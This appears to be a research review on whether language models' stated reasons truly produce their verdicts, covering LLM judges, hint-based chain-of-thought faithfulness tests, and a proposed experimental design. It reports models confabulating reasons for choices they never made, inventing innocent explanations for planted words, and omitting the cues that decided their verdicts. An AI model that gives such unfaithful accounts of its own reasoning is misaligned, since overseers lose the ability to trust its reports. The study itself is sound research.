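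Across these experiments, the style of the inserted text mainly affected whether models identified it as foreign, while its content mainly affected whether they returned to their usual preference. In longer conversations, models also relied on accidental clues such as leftover formatting tags, so a planted verdict needs the same formatting as a real one.

Models may also be no better at spotting changes to their own text than to another model's. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited the reasoning of four open models and warned them that this might have happened. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling edited reasoning from unedited, and they did about as well with another model's reasoning as with their own. When told that an irrelevant step had been inserted, they found it 42.5% to 89.5%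 of the time on one set of questions. They almost never found a paraphrased or deleted step.

These results suggest that models notice text that looks out of place but have little special knowledge of what they wrote. If so, a swap between a model's own conflicting answers would be particularly hard to detect. The model produced both dates itself, so a transcript containing 3 July looks just as natural as one containing 15 June.

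### A replaced word and an innocent explanation

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered models' answers as they were writing them. Whenever a model produced the word "the", Cetoli's software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Nineteen open models each went through 10,100 trials, one for each pairing of 100 factual questions with 101 substitutes.

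Cetoli measured the models' internal reactions using surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to a token. He averaged it over the eight tokens after the planted word. For all 19 models, this average was higher than in an undisturbed answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. An increase of 0.54 means the tokens were typically about 40% less probable than usual.

The written reactions varied much more. Individual models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of their replies. They said that a word had been replaced in fewer than 0.1% of all replies, and no model did so in more than 1.3% of its own. Most replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Internal and written reactions also did not match. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise in surprisal but remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its replies.

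Some models made up an innocent explanation. After "rowboat" appeared in its answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologized and wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" When "doormat" appeared in its answer about the alphabet, Qwen2.5-14B wrote that the user had made a typo. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful.

Some of these explanations are more reasonable than others. A typo is a reasonable guess, because odd words in ordinary text usually are typos, although the user had not made one. Claiming to have been playful is less reasonable, because it reports an intention that could not have produced the word. That claim resembles the explanations in Lindsey's experiment, except that nothing here was comparable to the activity matching the word that the experimenter had supplied there.

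The near-absence of correct reports is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because nobody asked the models whether something had interfered with their answers. The software also kept replacing "the" while they tried to comment, which corrupted one model's explanation into "lantern is replaced with lantern". The rise in surprisal does not show that the models internally recognized tampering, since an odd word makes the text after it harder to predict regardless of who wrote it. The models were also fairly small, and many were compressed to fit on one graphics card.

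Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated another of Lindsey's experiments, in which models report whether someone has added a concept to their activity. Large open models could often detect that something was unusual but could not identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". In a swap test, a model might therefore correctly deny choosing 3 July and still invent the reasons for its real choice.

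### Why a model accepts the swap

Suppose the model chose 15 June, but when the user says it chose 3 July, it defends 3 July. The model may be confabulating, accepting 3 July as its own choice without checking and supplying reasons to fit. It may be avoiding a contradiction of the user out of politeness. Or it may be treating the user's statement as evidence of what it chose, which would be sensible if its verdict is no longer in its context.

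Models could plausibly accept the false attribution out of politeness, since they often leave errors uncorrected that they can recognize. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that models challenged users' false statements less when answering an ordinary question than when asked to verify the statement. But politeness does not always prevent a correction. Nine of Wu's models almost never accepted the false attribution, yet some of these nine must have given way to pressure most of the time, because the median rate of doing so was 91.4%.

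The third explanation fits best when the verdict is hidden. If the verdict is visible, the transcript is better evidence than the user's memory, so a model that weighs the two properly should object. *Pushback in a Haystack* also found that models challenged a false statement less when it came from a textbook than from a friend. That could be sensible trust in a better source or deference to authority.

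The most useful control is to ask the model directly what it chose. The experimenter makes a third copy of the conversation, keeps the false attribution and replaces the request for reasons with a request to state the original verdict. A fourth copy can then vary the source of the claim, for example by saying that it comes from a saved log and not from the user's memory. The explanations predict different results:

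| Explanation | Date the model gives when asked directly | Effect of citing a saved log |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 3 July | Little change |
| Politeness | 15 June | Little change |
| User's word as evidence | 3 July | More acceptance |

The direct question works only if the verdict is still visible. It may also prompt a check that the model did not make when it was giving reasons, much as Petitmengin's interviews helped people recall their choices. So a model that answers "15 June" had access to the right date, but it may have overlooked it earlier rather than kept quiet out of politeness. The chain of thought can sometimes show which happened. If the model writes there that it chose 15 June but defends 3 July in its reply, it noticed the swap and did not say so. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the swap, both explanations remain possible.

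None of this shows whether the model treats claims about itself differently from other claims. To test that, the experimenter can present the original verdict as another assistant's, then falsely say that the other assistant chose 3 July and ask why. This adapts the control in which Kumaran and colleagues attributed Gemma's first answer to another model. If the model accepts the false claim as often about the other assistant as about itself, its acceptance probably reflects how it handles users' statements in general. If it accepts the claim more often about itself, self-attribution probably plays a part.

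A model that can't see its verdict can reasonably accept a user's claim that it chose 3 July. It could then honestly reply that it has no record of why, and give an argument for 3 July without presenting it as the reason for the choice. But if it writes that it chose 3 July because that date matched a published biography, it is describing a decision that never took place.

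## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

When a model gives reasons for a choice it never made, those reasons cannot have produced the choice. The reasons it gives for a real verdict may have produced it, but asking the model whether they did only yields another explanation that may be unreliable. Researchers therefore change something in the prompt and check whether the verdict and the rationale respond as expected if the stated reasons produced the verdict.

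### Looking for the cue in the rationale

The simplest test is to take a cue that changes verdicts and count how often the rationales mention it. In the birthday case, the experimenter moves the "newer" label from one date to the other and, when the verdict moves with it, checks whether the rationale mentions the label.

Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test on six judges, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They told the judge that one text in each pair dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. Then they exchanged the labels and measured how many percentage points this moved the first text's share of wins. Every judge favoured the text labelled 2025:

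| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Rationales mentioning the date | Creative texts: shift | Rationales mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 0% | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

A shift of 71 points means that Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever text carried the 2025 label in at least 71 of the 100 pairs. It would have preferred one of the two texts without labels, so the label decided one of the two verdicts in each of those pairs, or at least 71 of all 200 verdicts (about 35%). None of the rationales mentioned the date. *The Silent Judge*, an earlier study by Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani that used the same kinds of label, reports that the rationales attributed the verdicts to qualities of the content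 instead.

The same calculation makes the rationales in the two exceptions look less faithful. On factual answers, the label decided at least 18% of Gemma's verdicts, but 46% of its rationales mentioned the date. The averages do not show whether those mentions came in the verdicts that the label decided. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, 46% of Qwen3's rationales on factual answers mentioned it, although swapping those labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. A judge can mention a cue that had little effect, like the students who credited Nisbett and Wilson's word pairs.

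The reply format gave the judges little room to report other influences on their verdicts. The prompt told them to consider correctness and clarity, then give a verdict followed by a brief explanation of why the chosen text was better. This could reasonably be read as a request to describe the text rather than list everything that influenced the verdict. The study also ran each comparison only once, at temperature zero, and newer models have replaced all six judges.

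### What silence about a cue can prove

This test comes from research on chain-of-thought faithfulness. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) planted cues, such as a suggested answer, in multiple-choice questions. The models followed the cues but didn't mention them in their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention such hints either, although both reason at length before answering.

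Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, though they would keep using it for monitoring. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as false. It first reproduces the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the chains that led to a hinted answer did not mention the hint. It then tests the same chains in two other ways.

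One test replaced the model's whole chain of reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so those answers had depended on the reasoning. A second test adjusted the model's parameters until it unlearned a single reasoning step, then asked for the answer without reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer. Gemma 3 4B showed the reverse pattern, with more effect from the dots and less from unlearning, so the result depends partly on the method.

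A cue can also affect the verdict through a stated reason. The label "newer" might lead a model to recall an interview that mentions a June birthday. If the interview determines the verdict, a rationale that cites it gives a real reason, even if it doesn't mention the label.

An experimenter can measure how much of a cue's influence passes through the reasoning by moving the reasoning to a prompt without the cue. Let *R*₁ be reasoning written with the label on 15 June and *R*₀ reasoning written without any label. The part that the reasoning carries is:

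Pr(15 June | no label, *R*₁) − Pr(15 June | no label, *R*₀)

If the difference accounts for most of the label's effect, the label influenced the verdict mainly through the stated reasons, whereas a difference near zero means it acted by some other route. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports from an analysis of this type that hints can act through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention them. The method requires judges to write their reasoning before the verdict, which the judges in the experiment with date labels did not do.

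The paper's other, weaker argument is that if a chain omits the hint only because it is a summary, sampling more chains should eventually produce one that mentions it. When a hint was attributed to a professor, Gemma 3 4B had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. But if all questions were alike, a 13% chance per attempt would be enough to produce that result (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), so someone who read a single rationale would usually see no mention of the hint. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting.

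An incomplete rationale can mislead an overseer even if every sentence in it influenced the verdict. If putting a label on 3 July would have made the model look for an interview about July, the interview it cites doesn't explain why it chose 15 June.

### Relabelling texts of equal quality

A cue can influence a rationale without being mentioned in it. For example, a judge told that an expert wrote one answer might praise that answer's authority without mentioning the expert label. To detect this, Tapwal and colleagues compared the rationales that judges gave under different labels. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. Most of the experiments used 1,000 pairs of summaries, each pair consisting of two paraphrases of the same content by one model. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

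Without labels, the judges chose summary 1 in 46% to 55% of pairs. When a label said that a language model had written summary 1 and a traditional program summary 2, they chose summary 1 in 75% to 100% of pairs. They also chose summary 1 in 75% to 100% of pairs when the labels were exchanged, although a preference for the label "language model" should have made them favor summary 2.

The study scores the exchanged labels as having almost no influence, but its measure counts only movement towards the summary that the label favours. Here the verdicts moved a long way from an even split, towards the other summary. The presence of any labels may have made these judges favour summary 1, or the exchange may not have worked as intended. Either way, the near-zero score does not show that the judges resisted false labels.

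The reported distances between rationales probably weren't calculated with the published formula. Where a label left the verdict unchanged, the average distance between the labelled and unlabelled rationales was 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The published formula is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. The cosine is 1 when the representations point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. A distance of 0.78 would require a cosine of −0.56, but two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should not be so close to opposite.

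A second measure scores a rationale 1 if its wording is closer to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it is closer to a description of the other. The highest average, for Mistral 7B, was about 0.43, so most of its rationales were closer to the other label's description. The favoured label could still have shifted the wording towards it if the average for unlabelled rationales was even lower, but the study doesn't give that average. It also reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

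Comparing rationales this way is still useful if the experimenter knows how much they vary anyway. The experimenter can estimate this by making a trivial change to the prompt, such as adding a blank line, and measuring the distance between the rationales before and after it. A label has affected the rationale only if it causes a larger change than the trivial edit does.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

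Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations to support them. It cannot edit the notes afterwards. It then scores both summaries from the notes alone, and the totals determine the verdict.

In one experiment, the judges gave verdicts under swapped labels and then received the correct labels. They revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts with an ordinary prompt, but only 5% to 22% with fixed notes.

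Ties account for much of this difference. Judges with fixed notes called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, so they rarely picked a winner that could be overturned. But the notes seem to have done more than encourage ties. A third prompt, which listed the same four criteria without fixing any evidence, produced 71% to 84% ties without labels. With correct labels, ties fell to between 8% and 22%, while the judges with fixed notes hardly changed. Listing the criteria also made judges more vulnerable than the ordinary prompt did when the researchers padded one summary or made it sound more confident.

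The labels may not be the cause of the high revision rate under the ordinary prompt. Mistral 7B chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs, whether it was given the exchanged labels or the correct ones from the start. Yet when it was given the correct labels after its verdict, it revised 76% of its verdicts, rejecting the summary it had chosen under both sets of labels. Being corrected, or simply being asked again, could explain the revisions. A control that repeats the original labels and asks for the verdict again would separate these possibilities.

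A tie was the right verdict for most of these pairs. When two answers conflict, a tie can only mean that the model can't tell which is right. That would be honest if the question is about a birthday the model never learned, but unhelpful if an answer contains an arithmetic error the model could find. Results from near-equal summaries don't show whether fixed notes also help a judge pick the right answer when there is one. Verdict-first prompts did best in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, which is a reason not to assume that fixed notes help.

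The judges also saw the labels while writing their notes, so they could have picked quotations to suit the labels. A stricter version would withhold every cue until the notes are finished. For two conflicting answers, the experimenter could have the model write its notes on each in a separate, fresh context, so that neither comes first.

### Supplying what the rejected answer lacked

Rationales often say what is missing from the losing answer. If a model writes that it rejected 3 July because that answer gives no source, the experimenter can add a source and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, built a test on this idea:

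1. The model reads a question and four or six candidates with short profiles, and chooses one. It then names a candidate it ruled out and says what that profile lacks.
2. The experimenter adds a sentence that states the missing fact and asks the original question again in a fresh prompt.
3. In a control run, the added sentence is irrelevant but of similar length.
4. In two more runs, the experimenter adds the same two sentences to a candidate that the model never mentioned.

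The added fact doesn't have to be true of the candidate, because the test only concerns the model's stated reason that the profile omits it. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, giving the reason that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When a sentence about the director's death was added, the model switched to that film and cited the sentence. When the irrelevant sentence was added instead, it kept its original choice and gave the same reason again.

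Most cases were less clear-cut. For each of the two sentences, the table counts the cases in which only that sentence moved the choice to the ruled-out candidate. The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second, and Rastogi adjusted the p-values for twelve comparisons.

| Models and options | Cases | Only the missing fact moved the choice | Only the irrelevant sentence did | Odds ratio | Adjusted p |
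|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | About 380 | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | 0.021 |
| Three other models, four options | About 310 | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| The first three models, six options | About 550 | 32 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.149 |

The odds ratio of 3.57 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.54 to 8.26 and remains significant whichever of the three models Rastogi leaves out. The other two rows don't confirm this result, but they don't refute it either, since both lean the same way and the second includes only 16 cases. Supplying the one missing fact named in an explanation seldom changed the outcome. Even in the first row, it did so where the irrelevant sentence did not in only 25 of about 380 cases.

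Rastogi's strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence to a candidate's profile. With six options, the sentence changed the model's choice in 36 cases only when it was in the ruled-out candidate's profile, and in 9 cases only when it was in the unmentioned candidate's. This may be because models tend to name their second choice as the one they ruled out, so a small change to the text is enough to make it the first choice. Before any edit, the ruled-out candidate had about twice the probability of the unmentioned one. A check on cases where the two started with similar probabilities was too small to settle the question. In a conflicting pair, the rejected answer is always the second choice, so any experiment that edits it needs an irrelevant sentence as a control.

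The design also needs a control in which the experimenter supplies a relevant fact that the model never mentioned. A source or a date of death might attract a model whether or not it had complained about the omission. If unmentioned facts move the choice as often as the ones the model said were missing, the complaint doesn't explain the choice. Fluency also matters, because the inserted facts and the irrelevant sentences did not read equally naturally. In the third of cases where they were closest in fluency, the effect in the first row shrank to an odds ratio of 2.00 and was no longer significant.

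Checking the model's complaints against the profile doesn't require a second run. In about 32% of specific complaints, the profile contained what the model said was missing. Those complaints are false, but they may still be the actual reason for the verdict, since a model that overlooks a date can reject a film for lacking one.

An early version of Rastogi's program for reading the models' choices recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the replies that could be checked. Had the error remained, six of the twelve comparisons would have been significant instead of four.

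### Comparing the reasons for opposite verdicts

If reasons determine a verdict, the opposite verdict should come with different reasons. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models factual questions and showed them a document with a false answer. In one version, the user offered the document as a source that contradicted the model's earlier answer. In another, the prompt included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer in one version and rejected it in the other.

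Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured the cosine similarity between the remaining reasoning in each pair of responses. The similarity averaged 0.784 when the model had reached opposite answers and 0.817 when it had reached the same answer twice. When asked for Tsutomu Seki's occupation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said in both versions that he was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. In one version it then accepted that he might be a politician, as the document claimed, and in the other it rejected that claim.

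The similarity score mostly reflects the topic. Reasoning about two different questions had a similarity of only 0.140, so changing the question lowered the score about twenty times as much as changing the verdict did. A few words can reverse an argument while barely changing such a score. For example, "he is a politician" and "he is not a politician" score as nearly identical.

A model can give the same facts for opposite verdicts without being dishonest, just as two jurors can accept the same evidence and disagree about what it proves. But facts cited for both verdicts can't explain why the model chose one over the other, so the few sentences that differ are the ones to examine. GPT-4o's reasoning did change significantly with its answer, from citing specific facts in one version to disclaiming specific knowledge in the other. That finding rests on 12 cases, and other models contributed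 as few as three.

In the three models whose internal reasoning was available, that reasoning differed more between opposite answers (similarity 0.709) than the reasoning presented to the user did (0.787). Most of this gap came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jeripity Venkata advises overseers to read a model's stated confidence instead of its argument, but the support for this is weak. On obscure questions, confidence had a correlation of only 0.134 with whether the model had known the answer beforehand, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

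Dissimilar reasons can be a bad sign too, as when the model in the coin example changed its claims about mercury to suit its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found contradictions without planting any hint. When asked in separate conversations whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, models sometimes said yes to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. An experimenter who uses the test on conflicting answers should therefore sort the differences by hand or with a second model. Reasons repeated for both verdicts are uninformative, but contradictory factual claims show that at least one rationale is false.

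### Reading the answer before the reasoning

All these tests infer the order of events from text. With an open model, researchers can look for the answer in the model's internal activity before it writes any reasoning. Cox and colleagues did this on their four yes-or-no tasks. They averaged the activity just before the reasoning for questions the model went on to answer yes, did the same for questions it went on to answer no, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe for the answer.

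The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC of 0.99 or more for all five models on anachronisms and social judgments. AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sports questions and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, while the same model gained less than half a percentage point on anachronisms. The models seem to have reached the logic answers as they wrote and the others beforehand. This fits earlier findings, summarized in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

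An early answer doesn't make the later reasons false, since the same knowledge may have produced both, as with the Battle of Hastings. An overseer wants to know whether the verdict would have been different without the cue. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to predict this. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. A model that chose the hinted option might have switched to it because of the hint or might have chosen it anyway. The probes had to tell these cases apart, using only replies whose reasoning did not mention the hint.

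Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the finished text. By the end of the reasoning, they did better. In one experiment with Qwen3 8B, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning, close to chance accuracy in the middle and 95% accuracy near the end. So the model seems to have returned to the hint as it approached its answer.

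In one hint, a reply stating an answer was placed in the model's own turn, and the user then asked the model to explain that answer. This hint changed more answers than any other, including a suggestion attributed to an expert. The result fits the evidence that models treat text in their own turn as their own. However, this was also the only hint that presupposed that the answer already existed and needed explaining, which may have contributed to the effect.

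Probes of this kind learn from many examples of a hint whose position and content the researchers know. It is less clear that a model's internal activity helps identify a cause nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and find its cause by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a small program in 26 of 30 runs. When the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effects of such edits, with and without three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions.

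### When models report their reasons correctly

Some experiments find that models can describe how they decide. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted itself better than a second model trained on the same records of its behaviour, which suggests it had information the records lacked. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones.

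Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models can report the reasons for their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as apartments or holidays according to randomly assigned weights, such as how much natural light matters relative to quiet. Although the models were trained only on choices, they could then report the weights accurately. Further training improved their reports, including reports about other decisions.

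This is strong evidence against the view that a model's account of its decisions is always invented. The experimenters set the weights at random, so the models could not have guessed them from what people usually want in an apartment. But a weight is a lasting disposition that affects many choices. A model could accurately report that it gives quiet more weight than light and still be unable to report that a date label decided one close verdict.

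Karvonen and colleagues tested reports about single cases by showing a model its own reply and asking whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed it. Training on such questions made two models, with 8 and 397 billion parameters, much better at answering them. The improvement carried over to planted hints, which the training had not included. After training, the models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same transcripts.

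The researchers then compared self-prediction with prediction by another model, as Binder and colleagues had done. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on examples about themselves and about each other, and each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. This suggests that the models had learned how such systems behave and had no private view of their own decisions. However, Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2026) that found an advantage for self-prediction with planted hints. A correct prediction is useful to an overseer whether or not it comes from a private view. But without such a view, the model that reached the verdict has no special authority to explain it, and another model could explain it instead.

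Training models to give open explanations worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The explanations helped weak models predict what an edit would do, but they misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An experimenter can instead ask the model whether it would still have chosen 15 June if the other date had carried the label, and then move the label to check its answer.

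## Putting the tests together in one experiment

Each test so far varies one influence on a verdict. An experimenter who varies them all on the same pairs of conflicting answers can compare the sizes of their effects and see whether one influence changes the effect of another.

### Collecting the pairs

The questions need known, unchanging answers, so that the experimenter can score each answer without relying on a judge's opinion of it.

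1. Ask the model each question 100 times, always in a fresh context, and record how often it gives each answer.
2. In a separate conversation, ask the question and then ask the model to answer again, without hinting that its first answer was wrong. Repeat until two answers conflict.
3. Record which of the two the model wrote first.
4. Discard pairs whose answers differ much in length.

For the last step, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, accepted only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 20 words and at most 25%. Davidson and colleagues controlled length earlier by asking for answers of at most 100 or 250 words, which should leave fewer pairs to discard.

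The main analysis uses pairs with one correct answer. Pairs with two wrong answers, like the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave, are still useful for measuring the effect of cues, because neither answer has the advantage of being correct.

Some pairs should go into practice runs only. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) against refining prompts on the same questions that supply the final results, and calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

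### Crossing the factors

Each prompt contains an earlier exchange and a final message. In the earlier exchange, the user asks the question and the model gives one of the two answers. The final message lists both answers, without authors or dates, and asks for a choice and an explanation. Four factors vary:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Slot | The final message lists the correct answer first or second |
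| Time of generation | The model originally wrote the correct answer before or after the wrong one |
| Turn | The model's earlier turn contains the correct answer or the wrong one |
| Format | The model gives its verdict before its reasons or after them |

The experimenter can set slot, turn and format, so each pair appears in eight prompts, one for each combination. The order in which the two answers were generated is fixed for each pair, so the experimenter balances it by choosing equal numbers of pairs where the correct answer was generated first and pairs where it was generated second.

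The model wrote both answers, so the experimenter can put either one in its earlier turn without adding text the model didn't write. The design uses a completed turn because Khullar and colleagues could not insert ready-made text into a turn that a reasoning model was still writing. Reasoning models also complicate the format factor, because they may reason before the visible reply begins. A verdict at the top of the reply may therefore still come after reasoning. The experimenter should switch this reasoning off or analyse those runs separately.

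Prompt wording needs the same care. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two prompts with the same meaning and found that the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Using several wordings, spread evenly over the eight prompts, keeps the influence of one phrase from being mistaken for a real effect.

### Control arms

Five further arms help to explain whatever the main design finds:

| Control | Procedure | What it measures |
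|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | Put the same answer in both slots and allow a tie | Whether the model invents a preference |
| Masked answer | Replace the answer in the earlier turn with "xx" | The verdict without a visible commitment |
| Another model's answers | Use a conflicting pair from a different model in the same layout | Whether the effects require text the model wrote |
| Plain re-ask | Run exactly the same prompt again | Random variation |
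| False attribution | After the verdict, say that the model chose the other answer | Whether it gives reasons for a choice it never made |

A model can pass the control with identical answers and still have a strong position bias. Usami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 40 pairs of identical texts, and it declared a tie every time. They then gave it 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements. For 58 of these pairs, it chose the same position in both orders. Recognizing a duplicate is easy and doesn't show what a model does when two answers differ but neither is clearly better. A second version of this control should therefore forbid ties, as Buchanan and Foster did in their placebo with identical portfolios.

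The plain re-ask is necessary even at temperature zero, because commercial services can give different answers to the same prompt. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. Two runs of the same comparison disagreed in 0.13% to 9.7% of cases, depending on the judge and the test set. The true rates may be higher, because the service may sometimes have returned a stored reply. Rastogi's small open models were more consistent, repeating all 1,264 of their original choices when the prompt was unchanged.

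### One regression for all the factors

A logistic regression estimates how much each factor adds to the log-odds of a verdict. Call one answer in each pair X, chosen at random. The log-odds that the model chooses X are:

*dQ* + *bS* + *gG* + *tT* + *u*

- *Q* is +1 if X is correct, −1 if the other answer is, and 0 if both are wrong.
- *S* is +1 if X stands first and −1 if it stands second.
- *G* is +1 if the model wrote X later and −1 if it wrote X earlier.
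- *T* is +1 if X is in the model's earlier turn, −1 if the other answer is, and 0 if the turn is masked.
- *u* is the model's remaining preference for X in that particular pair.

The coefficients *d*, *b*, *g* and *t* measure the effects of correctness, slot, time of generation and turn. Format favours neither answer, so it has no term of its own and can only make the other effects larger or smaller. The regression therefore multiplies each of the four terms by *V*, which is +1 when the verdict comes first and −1 when the reasons do, and estimates four more coefficients for these products.

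The term *u* makes this a mixed-effects model, which accounts for several verdicts on the same pair. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends such models for AI tests, and its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* uses them to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. Their results on any one question were more consistent on the table-reading task, while the questions differed less from each other on the logical-fallacy task.

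The analysis needs a slot term even if both orders are shown equally often. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *OSCAR* that a judge's slot preference makes it look less sensitive to quality, even after averaging over the two orders. When the answers are close in quality, the apparent sensitivity is the true sensitivity multiplied by 1 − *D*², where *D* is the probability of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of choosing the second. A judge that chooses the first answer 90% of the time when both are equally good has a *D* of 0.8, so it appears only 36% as sensitive as it is. Correcting for this later is possible only if the data file records the order in which the answers appeared.

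Each model needs its own regression. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found no average self-preference across its judges, partly because some favoured their own output and others scored it lower. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant average effect once its regression allowed for differences between judges, although those differences were considerable.

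An experimenter also cannot borrow a slot coefficient from another study, because a model's position bias can vary between studies. On a set of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated a coefficient of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a strong preference for the last slot. But Norman and colleagues measured only a small position bias for Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. Similarly, R1-70b leaned towards the last slot in the study by Wang and colleagues but chose the first in more than 99% of the swapped comparisons that Liu and colleagues analysed.

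### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter has 200 conflicting pairs with one correct answer each. In half of them the model wrote the correct answer later. With the verdict before the reasons, each pair appears in four prompts, which gives 800 verdicts. The table shows how many verdicts out of 100 were correct:

| Slot of correct answer | Answer in the model's earlier turn | Correct answer written later | Correct answer written earlier |
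|---|---|---|---|
| First | Correct | 84 | 82 |
| First | Wrong | 51 | 49 |
| Second | Correct | 74 | 72 |
| Second | Wrong | 36 | 35 |

The experimenter converts each count to log-odds. For example, 84 correct verdicts give ln(84/16) = 1.66. The average of all eight values is 0.50, which estimates *d*. Half the difference between the averages of two groups of cells gives each of the other coefficients:

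| Coefficient | Averages compared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Slot, *b* | 0.79 (correct first) and 0.20 (correct second) | 0.30 |
| Turn, *t* | 1.29 (correct in turn) and −0.30 (wrong in turn) | 0.79 |
| Time of generation, *g* | 0.54 (correct later) and 0.45 (correct earlier) | 0.05 |

Regression software would give almost the same estimates here, because the effects add up. If all 800 verdicts were independent, the 95% margin of error on each coefficient would be about 0.16. But each pair contributes four verdicts, so they aren't fully independent. This does little harm to the estimates for slot and turn, since each pair serves as its own comparison, but the margins for correctness and time of generation should be wider.

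Placing the correct answer in the model's earlier turn has the largest effect. It raises that answer's chance of winning from 43% to 78%, averaged over the two slots on the log-odds scale. The slot has a smaller but clear effect, and there is no sign that the time of generation matters. Pooling the verdicts without accounting for the design gives 483 correct out of 800, or log-odds of 0.42 instead of 0.50. This is the shrinkage that Liu and colleagues describe.

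In the masked control, where no answer is visible in the earlier turn, the model is right on 138 of the 200 pairs when the correct answer comes first and on 110 when it comes second. These counts give the same estimates as before, *d* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.30.

To study the rationales, the experimenter compares 400 pairs of prompts that differ only in which answer the earlier turn contains. The verdict follows the turn in 165 pairs, moves the opposite way in 24 and stays the same in 211. In the plain re-ask, 12% of verdicts change. At that rate, 48 of the 400 pairs would show a random change, about 24 in each direction, so roughly 141 of the 165 are due to the turn.

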